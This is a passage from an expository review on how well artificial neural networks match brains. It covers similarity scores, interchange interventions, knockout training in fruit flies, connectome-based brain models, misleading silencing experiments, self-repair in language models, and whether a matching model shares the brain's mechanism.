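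Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, tested which visual features account for good predictions of activity in IT, a high-level visual area in monkeys that is important for recognising objects. They concluded that good predictions are not a good measure of alignment. Feather and colleagues dispute the related claim that the background of the images accounts for a disproportionate share of the predictions. IT neurons carry information about things other than an object's category, so a good model should predict that activity too. Both points can be correct. A network that captures how IT responds to backgrounds predicts real neural activity, but its score is then less informative about how IT recognises objects.

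### Other animals as the standard

A corrected score of 0.6 could be poor or excellent, depending on how similar two animals' brains are. Feather and colleagues propose the NeuroAI Turing Test, which judges a model against the similarity between animals. Researchers choose a score and compute it between every pair of animals and between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of values, and the model's distances to the animals are not systematically larger than the distances between animals. A model of a whole animal must also match its behaviour.

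Feather and colleagues report that some models already reach about 90% of the similarity between animals for IT recordings in a widely used dataset, and nearly 90% for mouse visual cortex. In these cases they recommend new datasets over small improvements on the old ones. Models fall far short for the dorsomedial frontal cortex of monkeys, and for RSA comparisons with brain scans of people listening to sounds.

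The statistical part of the test is weak with few animals. Three animals give three distances between animals and three between the model and an animal. A two-sided rank-sum test on two groups of three values can't give a $p$-value below 0.1, so it would never reject a model at the usual level of 0.05, and the outcome would depend entirely on the second condition. Feather and colleagues treat the test's leniency as a limitation of the data, which larger recordings can reduce. A network layer may also have far more units than the number of neurons an experimenter can record from one animal, which gives a regression from the network an advantage over a regression from another animal.

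The test does not determine which score to use, since every score defines its own version of the test. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, derive that choice from data as well. They look for the strictest set of transformations that can still map one animal's responses accurately onto another's, and then allow only those transformations between model and brain. A model should therefore be allowed to match the brain by mixing neurons only if matching two animals also requires mixing.

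### Swapping activity and checking behaviour

All the scores so far are correlational, so activity that a network never uses counts as much as activity that drives its behaviour. Interchange interventions, a form of activation patching, address this weakness. Researchers replace only the part of a network's activity that they believe encodes one variable.

Suppose the sum of two units' activity encodes a count, and the difference between them encodes something else. One input produces (3, 1), a count of 4, and another produces (2, 4), a count of 6. Copying only the first unit's activity from the second run into the first gives (2, 1), a count of 3, which matches neither run. To transfer the count, researchers have to change the sum to 6 and keep the difference at 2, which gives (4, 2). If the network then behaves as it would for a count of 6, and its behaviour is otherwise unchanged, it uses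 the sum as its count.

In general, a rotation $Q$ turns the activity so that the variable occupies its own coordinates, and a matrix $D$ with ones and zeros on its diagonal selects those coordinates:

$$\hat h=Q^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q\,h_{\text{recipient}}+D\,Q\,h_{\text{donor}}\big].$$

Distributed alignment search keeps the network's weights fixed and trains $Q$ to make the network's behaviour after each swap match the prediction. The score is the share of new swaps after which the network behaves as predicted. Restricting $Q$ to rotations or other simple maps matters because, according to Sutter and colleagues, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear map could align almost any hypothesis with a network.

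*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) extends the method to swaps between networks. Each network gets its own rotation into a shared set of coordinates, and researchers swap activity within each network and between networks in both directions. The reported score is the one from the worst direction. This test is stricter than model stitching, an older method that maps one network's whole activity into another and runs the rest of the second network. Stitching can use information that the first network carries but that never affects its output. It can also succeed by finding a single state that produces each correct output, even if the second network normally produces that output from many different states.

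Grant trained small networks to receive a series of symbols and then produce the same number of responses. Two recurrent networks of the same type, trained from different random weights, could exchange activity successfully. RSA scores were still low for the layer that represents the input symbols, partly because the calculation used ranks instead of actual distances.

The comparison of a recurrent network with a transformer is more informative, because the correlational scores largely did not detect a difference in how the two networks count. RSA and CKA suggested some similarity between their internal states, but swapping states between them mostly failed. The swaps failed because the recurrent network carries the count forward in its state, while the transformer works it out again at each step from the earlier symbols. Changing the transformer's state at one step therefore does not change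 its later counting.

### When researchers can only record one of the systems

Experimenters can usually record an animal's neurons but can't write a chosen pattern of activity into them. They can still swap activity from the animal's recordings into a network, but Grant found that training on these swaps alone did not produce a rotation that also worked in the opposite direction.

The proposed solution uses earlier recordings as a substitute for the missing intervention. Suppose a swap should leave the recorded system with a count of 6. Researchers look through its recordings for a state in which the count really was 6, and train the rotation so that the swapped state $\hat h$ comes close to that recorded state $h^*$. The extra term in the training objective is

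$$\tfrac12\lVert \hat h-h^*\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h^*),$$

which rewards both a small distance and a similar direction.

Grant tested this on pairs of recurrent networks, treating one network in each pair as if it could only be recorded. Swaps into that network worked better than with two forms of stitching, and swaps out of it still worked as well as in the full method. But Grant could measure how well swaps into it worked only because the network was artificial, which made those swaps possible. The published scores also come from the point in training when those swaps worked best, which nobody could identify in an animal.

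A real recording would be noisy and miss some neurons, and researchers could label the recorded states only if they knew which variables the animal represents. Grant accepts that confirming an alignment with a brain would still require stimulation, such as optogenetics. The method could realistically reduce how much stimulation an experiment needs, because researchers could train the alignment on recordings and use stimulation only for the final test.

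### Interventions that create unnatural states

A swap can put a network into a state that it never reaches on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain this geometrically in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. If all the natural states for one type of input lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that exhaustive swapping of single coordinates has this effect for almost any shape, the exception being a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured such departures in language models for three common methods, including sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search.

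Some departures from natural states are harmless because the later layers ignore the direction of the change. Others can make a wrong explanation look right. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units and two classes of input, A and B. Natural inputs of class A activate the first or second hidden unit, and those of class B activate none. When the researchers added the average difference between the classes to the class B states, the output changed to A. For one of the two class B inputs, however, this happened only because the third unit, which no natural input activates, switched on. In that case the output seemed to confirm the hypothesis, but the change came through a pathway the network does not normally use.

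An unnatural state can also seem harmless in one context but change the network's behaviour in another. Testing every context to rule this out is impractical, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves a network from its natural states and repeating the intervention in several contexts.

As a partial remedy, they trained rotations with the same kind of extra term that Grant used for systems that researchers can only record. In a language model, this moved the swapped states closer to natural ones without reducing the accuracy of the swaps. In small artificial tests, rotations trained with a modified version of the term also transferred better to new cases. But a state close to the natural ones can still activate a hidden pathway.

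## Silencing the same cells in the animal and in the model

Experimenters can rarely perform an interchange intervention in an animal, but they can often switch off one type of cell. If a network model has a unit that represents that cell type, they can switch off the unit too and compare the effects. Switching off the unit alone would show only what the model depends on. Comparing the effects is a harder test than matching normal activity, because a network can reproduce normal activity and still respond wrongly when a unit is switched off.

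### Knockout training

Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) used silencing both to build and to test a model in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*. They studied how a male fruit fly uses vision to court a female, chasing her and vibrating his wings to sing. What he sees reaches the central brain through a bottleneck of visual projection neurons, which include 57 known types called LC and LPLC neurons. All the neurons of one type send their axons to the same small region, so many researchers thought of each type as a separate channel that detects one feature and drives one behaviour. LPLC2 neurons, for example, respond to looming objects and trigger an escape take-off.

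Cowley and colleagues blocked the synapses of 23 of these types, one type per male, and recorded 459 courting pairs, including 75 with normal males. Males with LC10a or LC9 silenced often failed to start chasing. Silencing LC6 or LC26 made males chase more persistently. Silencing any one type disrupted courtship less than blindness did.

They then trained a network to predict the male's behaviour from a reconstruction of what he had seen over the previous 300 ms. Its six outputs were his forward, sideways and turning velocities and the probabilities of three kinds of song. A middle layer had only 23 units, one for each silenced type. In what they call knockout training, they set a unit to zero whenever the training example came from a male with the corresponding type silenced.

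A simplified case shows why this ties units to neurons when ordinary fitting does not. Suppose the behaviour $y$ is a weighted sum of the activities $h_k$ of the cell types, with weights $w_k$. Two types with activities 3 and 1 and weights of 1 give $y=4$, but so does a network whose two units both have an activity of 2. Data from normal flies can't distinguish the two. Silencing the first type leaves 1 in the fly and 2 in the network, so knockout training rejects this network. In general,

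$$y-y_{\setminus k}=w_k h_k,$$

where $y_{\setminus k}$ is the behaviour with type $k$ silenced. The change in behaviour therefore follows the activity of type $k$ from stimulus to stimulus, up to a constant factor. If silencing a type changes nothing, $w_k$ is zero and the data say nothing about that type's activity, a limitation that Cowley and colleagues acknowledge.

Silenced and normal males do not see the same things, so subtracting one recording from another would not be enough to isolate the effect of silencing. For example, a male with LC9 silenced spends much less time near the female. The network therefore has to estimate what both males would do with the same view. In simulations with known cell activity, knockout training recovered the activity and the contribution of every cell type whose silencing changed behaviour.

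### Checking the units against neurons

The trained network reproduced the differences between males with different cell types silenced. Across the 23 types, its predictions of average forward velocity and of sine song, one of the male's two main kinds of song, correlated with the data at 0.87 or more. But the training data included males from all 23 groups, so this does not show that the network could predict the effect of silencing a type without training on males in which that type was silenced.

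Calcium imaging gave a more independent check, because the network had not been trained on neural data. Cowley and colleagues recorded five of the types in males held in place on a floating ball while a simulated female moved and changed size in front of them. The unit assigned to each type predicted its responses with an average noise-corrected $R^2$ of about 0.35. Networks with the same architecture predicted the responses less well if trained without knockouts, or with dropout, which switches off units at random.

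An $R^2$ of 0.35 leaves most of the response unexplained. When Cowley and colleagues predicted each cell type's response from a weighted combination of all 23 units, $R^2$ rose to about 0.65 on held-out data. The network therefore contained more information about each cell type than its assigned unit did, and the one-to-one match was only partial. Part of the mismatch may come from the males' behavioural state, since they were courting in the training data but not during imaging.

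For the rest of their analysis, Cowley and colleagues used the one of ten trained copies that best predicted both behaviour and neural responses. Because the imaging data helped to select that copy, they aren't a fully independent test of it.

### Many cell types for each behaviour

Silencing many combinations of cell types is easier in the network than in flies. Cowley and colleagues switched off the unit whose loss did the least harm to the predictions, then the next, and so on until the predictions failed. Switching off any one unit alone had little or no effect on predictions for normal males. When the simulated female changed only in size, they could switch off ten units without changing the male's predicted forward velocity, but switching off the other 13 instead changed it greatly.

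Most units contributed to several behaviours, and every behaviour depended on several units. Even LPLC2, known for its role in escape, encoded the female's size and contributed to the male's forward velocity. Cowley and colleagues conclude that combinations of cell types drive courtship, rather than one channel for each behaviour.

The wiring of the silenced cell types could allow them to work together. In the connectome of a female fly, about 60% of the cell types that send input to the silenced types connect to at least two of them, and about 56% of the downstream types receive input from at least two. This doesn't show that the silenced types work together in courtship, and a male's wiring may differ.

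The behavioural evidence for the conclusion comes almost entirely from the network. It was trained on flies with one cell type silenced at a time, and no fly had several types silenced, so the network's behaviour with ten units off is an extrapolation. The network predicts, for instance, that LC13 and LC22 are among the strongest contributors to forward velocity, and silencing both in the same males would test that.

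### Weakening inhibition in a trained network

Networks trained on a task rarely have units that correspond to identified cell types, but researchers can still match broad classes of cell. *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks* (Aquino, Kim and Rungratsameetaweemana, 2026) does this for excitatory and inhibitory neurons, using recurrent networks with 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory units. In each trial, a network received two stimuli in sequence, each +1 or −1, and a cue indicating which of two rules to apply. Under the "pro" rule, the correct output was +1 if the stimuli matched and −1 if they differed. Under the "anti" rule, these outputs were reversed.

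Aquino and colleagues trained 20 networks, sorted the connections by the type of unit at each end and by which cue the units preferred, and halved the strength of one group at a time. In an example network, weakening the inhibition onto inhibitory units that preferred the anti cue made the network apply the pro rule regardless of the cue. Across the 20 networks, weakening connections between inhibitory units badly impaired performance, weakening those from excitatory to inhibitory units had a modest effect, and weakening those between excitatory units did almost nothing. One unit in five is inhibitory, so only about 4% of the possible connections run between inhibitory units, and the number of connections changed does not explain the large effect.

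Weakening the connections from inhibitory to excitatory units also changed these networks' performance significantly. *The Circuit that Lets Your Brain Think and See* (Currin, 2026), Columbia Engineering's account of the study, therefore oversimplifies when it reports that weakening other types of connection left performance largely intact. The difference between connection types was clearer after Aquino and colleagues split the network into a sensory module, which received the stimuli, and a higher module, which received the cue. In the split network, only weakening the connections between inhibitory units removed the cue's influence on the activity.

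An inhibitory neuron that suppresses another inhibitory neuron frees the excitatory neurons that the second one was holding down. This is called disinhibition, and a cue could use it to control which neurons respond to a stimulus. Mouse visual cortex has a well-known arrangement of this kind, in which VIP cells inhibit SST cells, which in turn inhibit excitatory cells. (The names come from molecules the cells express.)

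To look for the effect in an animal, Aquino and colleagues reanalysed public recordings from the primary visual cortex of mice that had to locate a patch of stripes standing out from a background. The recorded neurons responded directly to a part of the image that was identical whether it belonged to the patch or the background, so any difference in activity reflected context. A decoder could tell the two cases apart from the neurons' activity, but its accuracy fell when the original experimenters silenced VIP cells with light.

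The match between model and mouse is loose. The researchers weakened connections between inhibitory units in the networks, while silencing VIP cells in the mouse removed their effect on every target. The context was a rule for the networks and the surrounding image for the mice. Aquino and colleagues used only the trials in which the stripes' orientation marked out the patch, partly because the original experiment had found the largest effects of the light on firing in those trials. A decoder can also lose accuracy just because neurons fire less. If disinhibition through SST cells is the mechanism, silencing VIP cells should matter much less when SST cells are silent too. An experiment that silenced both could test this. According to Currin, Rungratsameetaweemana says that nobody yet knows why this kind of flexible processing needs this particular wiring.

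### Predicting which neurons make a fly feed

In the studies by Cowley and Aquino, researchers already had the silencing data when they built or checked their models. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, made predictions with a model of the fly's brain and then tested many of them with new experiments. The model contains 127,400 neurons and needs no training. The voltage $v_i$ of each neuron and its synaptic input $g_i$ follow

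$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=\frac{g_i-(v_i-V_{\text{rest}})}{T},\qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt}=-\frac{g_i}{\tau},$$

where $T$ is 20 ms and $\tau$ is 5 ms. When another neuron fires, $g_i$ jumps by 0.275 mV for each of its synapses onto neuron $i$, upwards for excitation and downwards for inhibition. Neuron $i$ fires when its voltage is 7 mV above rest.

The 0.275 mV value is the model's only free parameter. In these equations, a jump in $g_i$ raises the voltage by at most about 16% of the jump's size. A single spike must therefore arrive through at least about 160 excitatory synapses to make a resting neuron fire, and most neurons need several inputs close together in time.

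When a hungry fly tastes sugar or water, it extends its proboscis, the tube through which it feeds. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts its largest segment. Shiu and colleagues used genetic lines that label 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region. They activated each type in the model and checked whether MN9 fired, then activated the same type in living flies with light and checked whether the proboscis extended. In a second experiment, they used light to silence 11 cell types that respond to water in the model, and measured whether flies extended the proboscis to water less often.

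| Experiment in flies | Types predicted to have an effect | Of these, had one | Types predicted to have no effect | Of these, had none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating 106 cell types | 11 | 10 | 95 | 91 |
| Silencing 11 cell types during a taste of water | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

In the activation screen, the model was right about 95% of the cell types, but predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 87%. Its positive predictions are more impressive. Only 14 of the 106 types moved the proboscis, and the model identified 10 of them with one false positive. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiment, or 84% excluding the activation screen.

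The particular wiring mattered too. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire every time with the real connection weights, but in only 1 of 100 simulations with shuffled weights.

In the model, a group of taste neurons labelled by the receptor Ir94e inhibited MN9, though not enough to block the response to strong sugar. Activating these neurons with light in flies reduced proboscis extension to weak sugar but did not stop it to strong sugar. Earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to low concentrations of salt, which was probably a misreading.

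Activating a cell type called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis, but the model predicted no effect. Phantom appears to inhibit a neuron that inhibits the neuron Roundup, which excites MN9. Activating Phantom in a fly may therefore release Roundup from inhibition. Neurons in the model are silent until something drives them, so there was no inhibition to release, and the model could not show the kind of disinhibition Aquino and colleagues studied.

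Another cell type, Usnea, matters for feeding in flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suppressed a gene in Usnea cells alone that flies need to process neuropeptides (small signalling molecules that can act beyond synapses), and the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. Usnea probably signals partly through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

Silencing a neuron in the model generally had the largest effect when sugar input was weak, because strong input activated other routes to MN9. The model predicted that silencing would reduce MN9's firing by more than 20% for only three of five cell types that earlier experiments had found necessary for feeding on sugar. Experiments comparing the model with flies therefore need sugar concentrations at which silencing the neuron might have an effect.

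### Estimating causal strengths from random stimulation

Shiu and colleagues gave every synapse the same strength, apart from its sign. In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) propose measuring how strongly neurons influence one another in a living fly, and call the resulting map the effectome.

The difficulty is the one that produced false line attractors in the simulations of Qian and colleagues, where unrecorded neurons drove the recorded ones. Let $X$ be the activity of one neuron, $Y$ that of another, and $Z$ an unrecorded input to both. An experimenter shines a randomly varying light $L$ on a fly in which only $X$ is sensitive to light, so that

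$$X=\alpha L+Z,\qquad Y=\beta X+\gamma Z,$$

where $\beta$ is the influence of $X$ on $Y$. The light varies at random, so it is uncorrelated with $Z$. The covariance of $L$ and $Y$ is then $\beta$ times the covariance of $L$ and $X$, which gives

$$\beta=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(L,Y)}{\mathrm{cov}(L,X)}.$$

For example, let $\alpha=\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, and let $L$ and $Z$ each have variance 1. A regression of $Y$ on $X$ gives 0.5, wrongly implying a connection, but the formula gives the correct answer, 0. Statisticians call $L$ an instrumental variable. The method assumes that the light affects the brain only through the neurons made sensitive to it. If the fly sees the light and reacts, the estimate is wrong.

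A fly's brain has over ten billion ordered pairs of neurons, far too many to estimate this way directly. Pospisil and colleagues therefore combine the data with a prior expectation from the connectome. They expect the effect of one neuron on another to be close to zero if there are no synapses between them, and otherwise proportional to the number of synapses, with the sign determined by the transmitter. With enough data, the estimates can depart from this expectation. In a simulation of 121,327 neurons, using the connectome reduced the estimation error at least tenfold.

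Pospisil and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a fly. In their simulation, the true strengths came from a distorted copy of the connectome that also supplied the prior, so the prior was bound to help. They acknowledge that real effects may relate only weakly to synapse counts. The counts could mislead for a cell like Usnea.

They also suggest starting with the patterns of activity that the wiring alone would sustain most strongly. The top ten they found involve about 50 neurons each on average, few enough to stimulate and record. The strongest matched a circuit that other researchers had proposed for comparing motion on the two sides of the fly. The functions of these circuits are still only predictions.

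An effect measured with weak random light describes how the brain responds to small changes around its current state. Silencing a whole cell type is a much larger change, and it can push the remaining neurons into a state they never normally reach. An interchange intervention can do something similar to an artificial network.

### When silencing misleads

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports the zebra finch experiments mentioned earlier, in which suddenly silencing a song region and permanently damaging it gave different results. Firing thresholds could explain how sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits and why the song can later recover. Suppose a downstream neuron needs an input of 8 to fire. It receives a steady 5 from the region under study and another 5, carrying the song's pattern, from elsewhere. Silencing the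 region leaves an input of 5, so the neuron stops firing even though the pattern still reaches it. If its threshold falls to 4 over the following days, the song returns. In this example the region provides only background input, but an experimenter who used only sudden silencing might conclude that it generates the song.

Permanent damage can mislead in the opposite direction, making an important region look unnecessary, because the animal may recover once another region takes over its function. *Methods matter*, a review of silencing and lesion techniques, describes how monkeys that lose either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus have only temporary difficulty moving their eyes, while those that lose both have lasting problems. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, told Reardon (2015), in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, that the brain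 operates on several time scales, so any one manipulation may reveal only part of how it works.

Recovered behaviour may also come from a different circuit. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that permanently muting many inhibitory neurons in a songbird's premotor area degraded the song for 30 to 90 days. The birds then sang much as before, but single neurons in the area still fired less than normal when the lights were off. We should not expect a model of the normal circuit to match these birds, even though their song recovered.

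In a 2016 experiment on mice described by Hu and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that the brain can compensate for silenced neurons within a single trial. Neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex, on both sides of the brain, hold a plan for the coming movement during a delay. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity left its usual path but quickly returned once the silencing stopped. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay. Either side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. A researcher who silenced one side and looked only at the end of the delay could wrongly conclude that it plays no part. Ablating two components of a network together can reveal this kind of interaction, but a single recurrent network with no division into two sides would have no parts that correspond to the two sides of the brain.

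Artificial networks compensate too, even though their weights stay fixed during a run. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer of a language model (a layer that moves information between words) and found that another layer partly made up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which disables random units during training and so might have taught the models to cope with missing parts.

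Some of this repair is a by-product of heads that work against each other. Suppose one head adds 4 to the score of the correct word, and a second head responds by subtracting 1.5. Removing the first head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 2.5, and the first head appears to contribute less than the 4 it added. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied how GPT-2 Small chooses the right name to complete a sentence. When the three main heads that copy the name are ablated, two opposing heads account for 39% of the self-repair.

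*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in models of different sizes and families. In Pythia-1B, it occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no later attention layers to compensate for them. The repair was seldom complete, so ablation usually showed that a head mattered but underestimated how much.

These cases involve different kinds of compensation. In a language model and in the mouse's motor cortex, the remaining parts respond immediately, without any change in their connections. The songbirds recover over days or weeks, which a network with fixed weights can't do. A fair comparison has to match the time scale, so after permanent damage in the animal, researchers should retrain the network with the same part missing.

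This problem could affect Cowley and colleagues' method because the toxin they used blocks synapses permanently. Their males may have adjusted to the loss before the recording began. Knockout training attributes the whole difference in behaviour to the missing unit, as if the other cells worked as usual. If the other cells had partly compensated, the network would underestimate what the silenced type normally does. Silencing the same types briefly with light would show how much the males had adjusted, but could also disturb downstream neurons that rely on steady input. If both methods changed courtship in the same way, neither adjustment nor disturbance would be likely to have affected the result.

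## What a match can establish about mechanism

Silencing the same cell type in a model and an animal tests one prediction at a time. Much of the other evidence relies on a broader argument that researchers seldom write out:

1. The network matches the animal in its activity, its behaviour or both.
2. An interpretability method finds that the network uses mechanism M.
3. Systems that match in this way use the same mechanism.
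4. Therefore the animal uses M.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, so anyone who doubts it has to doubt at least one of them.

### What a match has to contain

A network can match an animal on one similarity score and not on another, so the first premise means little until researchers specify what has to match. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than just redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, quote two conditions for this mapping. The model's variables must correspond to identifiable parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts.

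Flyvis meets the first condition unusually well because its units stand for known cell types. It meets the second only in part. In the fly, Mi9 changes how strongly T4 responds to another input, but no input in Flyvis's equations can have this effect. Units in the Stanford retina network resemble real interneurons, but one unit can excite some targets and inhibit others, so its connections can't all correspond to those of real cells. In the recurrent networks trained on the monkeys' task, only organisational features, such as a direction in the population's activity, are candidates for a mapping.

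Cao and Yamins broadly accept this requirement but want to allow more abstraction. They ask for a model that can be run and produces the phenomenon, and for a mapping from model to brain that follows the same rules as a mapping between two animals' brains. If a neuron in one monkey has no exact counterpart in another, the model doesn't have to contain one either.

Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, rejects Kaplan and Craver's claim that all explanations in neuroscience work by mapping parts of a model onto parts of a mechanism. Kaplan and Craver also hold that a model explains more as it includes more of the relevant detail. Ross analyses a dynamical model that fits Robert Batterman's account of minimal models, which explain why systems with different details behave alike. On that view, a line attractor could explain how a monkey and a network both keep a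 running total even if none of their parts correspond, but an experimenter could not use it to work out which cells to silence.

### Many explanations of one network

The premise that a method finds mechanism M in the network assumes there is a single mechanism to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check huge numbers of possible explanations. Their first example had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

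They listed every sub-network, kept those that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and looked for ways to label each unit as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect sub-networks with an average of 535.8 consistent labellings each, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and using interchange interventions to look for units that could implement each step. They found 159 placements with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

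If a unit's activity is the sum of two binary inputs, it can be 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who counts anything above 0 as "on" will conclude that the unit computes OR, while one who counts only 2 as "on" will conclude that it computes AND. Both labels fit the unit's activity, and similar choices at other units multiply the number of possible labellings.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two to five units, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

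These counts probably overstate the problem. A sub-network had to be correct only on noisy versions of four input combinations, and it could include parts it did not need. Testing on a wider range of inputs, or excluding sub-networks with unneeded parts, would remove some of the candidates. But Méloux and colleagues report that more than one explanation remained even when they chose the simplest or sparsest. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and requiring a causal justification for anything left out.

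On a pragmatic view, several explanations of a network are acceptable if each lets researchers predict and control it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) similarly rejects the idea that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. A neuron's firing can be one step in a mechanism, and the opening and closing of its ion channels is a mechanism at a lower level. Researchers can choose whichever level suits their purpose.

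This reply works well for explanations at different levels, but Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations at the same level. If two explanations of flyvis placed the same operation in different cell types, an experimenter would have to silence different cells to test each one. The explanations could not both be right about the fly, even if both predicted the network's output perfectly.

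### Many circuits with one rhythm

The lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that drives stomach muscles, is a well-known challenge to the premise that matching systems share a mechanism. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. Pacemaker neurons inhibit two kinds of follower neuron, LP and PY, which fire as they rebound from the inhibition, LP before PY.

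Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, with conductances from 0 to 100 nanosiemens. Trying every combination gave 20,250,000 circuits, of which 4,047,375 (20%) fired in the right order. They compared the circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of each burst, and 452,516 circuits (2.2%) fell within the animals' range on all 15.

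An even closer match did not determine the circuit's parameters. Prinz and colleagues picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit from the 452,516 and found 534, 633 and 207 others, respectively, that were within 10% of them on all 15 measures. In these groups, the strength of most synapses still ranged from zero to the highest value tested.

The match did narrow down one synapse. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a match on the odds of a hypothesis $H$:

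$$\frac{P(H\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{not }H\mid\text{match})}=\frac{P(\text{match}\mid H)}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}.$$

Three of the six strengths tested for the synapse from LP to PY are at most 3 nS (0, 1 and 3 nS), so the odds that the synapse is this weak start at 1 to 1. Among the 452,516 matching circuits, 99.9% have a synapse this weak, so the match raises the odds to 999 to 1. This synapse is in fact weak in the animal. The fast synapse from the pacemaker to PY, however, was equally likely to have any of the six strengths among the matching circuits, so the match is no evidence about its strength.

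All the simulated circuits shared one wiring plan, although some synapses had a strength of zero. A defender of the premise could therefore say that only the settings of a single mechanism varied. Whether that reply succeeds depends on how specific M is. A claim that the pacemaker sets the period holds up, since the fast, medium and slow circuits used different pacemaker models, but a claim that the rhythm needs a strong fast synapse onto PY does not.

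Prinz and colleagues describe their circuits as only semi-realistic. The simulation left out two cell types, and requiring the circuits to respond properly to neuromodulators might have ruled out more of the circuits. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of simulated circuits can show how much real circuits vary. But Prinz and colleagues also cite experimental measurements in which the density of a single current in the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals.

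Claims about what a circuit tolerates can also hold across circuits with different parameters. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes simulations of 100 versions of the pyloric circuit with different parameters but similar output. The rhythm withstood changes in synaptic conductances better than changes in the neurons' own conductances.

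Earlier sections described other cases of systems that match but work differently, including false line attractors in models fitted to partial recordings, synaptic strengths that a connectome does not determine, and differences within the flyvis ensemble.

### Whether hard tasks leave fewer solutions

In a companion paper, Cao and Yamins defend inferring a shared mechanism from a match when the task is hard. They define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A can also solve B. Harder tasks therefore have fewer solutions, a claim they call the contravariance principle. Many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Two systems that can do the harder task are more likely to work alike.

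They also use a version of the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. Networks trained only to categorise photographs predicted activity in several visual areas of the monkey brain, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if networks and brains had nothing important in common. The prediction was not easy, since untrained networks, shallower networks and layers matched to the wrong brain area all did worse.

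Cao and Yamins do not claim that every task has a unique solution. If a task has many solutions, evolution may have arrived at one of them by historical accident, and we would have no particular reason to expect a network trained on the task to arrive at the same one.

Having fewer solutions also doesn't mean that they are similar. When Prinz and colleagues compared circuits most closely, fewer than one in 700 of the previously matching circuits still matched, yet most synapses still covered the full range of strengths. The definition of difficulty is also limited because it can rank two tasks only if every solution to one also solves the other.

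Results from Méloux and colleagues partly support the principle. The number of explanations fell as they trained networks to compute more logic gates at once, up to four gates, but the changes beyond that were not statistically significant. They also found that larger networks have more explanations, which fits Cao and Yamins' suggestion that modellers use networks just large enough for the task.

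Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved a more precise version for artificial networks. They measure a task's difficulty at a given layer by $m$, the smallest number of units whose nonlinearity a network of that design has to use there to solve the task. Suppose two networks solve the task, and a linear map converts one network's activity into the other's at this layer and at the next. If the layer has $d$ units, and the units in use meet some technical conditions, then

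$$\text{share of units with an individual counterpart}\ \ge\ \frac{m}{d}.$$

If the layer has 100 units and the task requires 60 of them, at least 60 have a counterpart in the other network that differs only in scale. This is because a rectified unit's response has a kink where the unit switches on, and a linear map cannot remove the kink. If the next layers also match, the kinks in the two networks must coincide.

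A second theorem shows that if two networks agree linearly at the last layer compared, they also agree unit by unit in the earlier layers. It applies to "minimal" networks, roughly those without redundant units, and holds except for a vanishingly small set of parameter values. Yamins and Nayebi say that researchers still need to test whether brains are minimal and whether learning avoids those exceptional values. They speculate that minimality gives an evolutionary advantage by saving energy. But each side of the mouse's motor cortex can hold a movement plan alone, and this redundancy is a reason to doubt that brains are strictly minimal.

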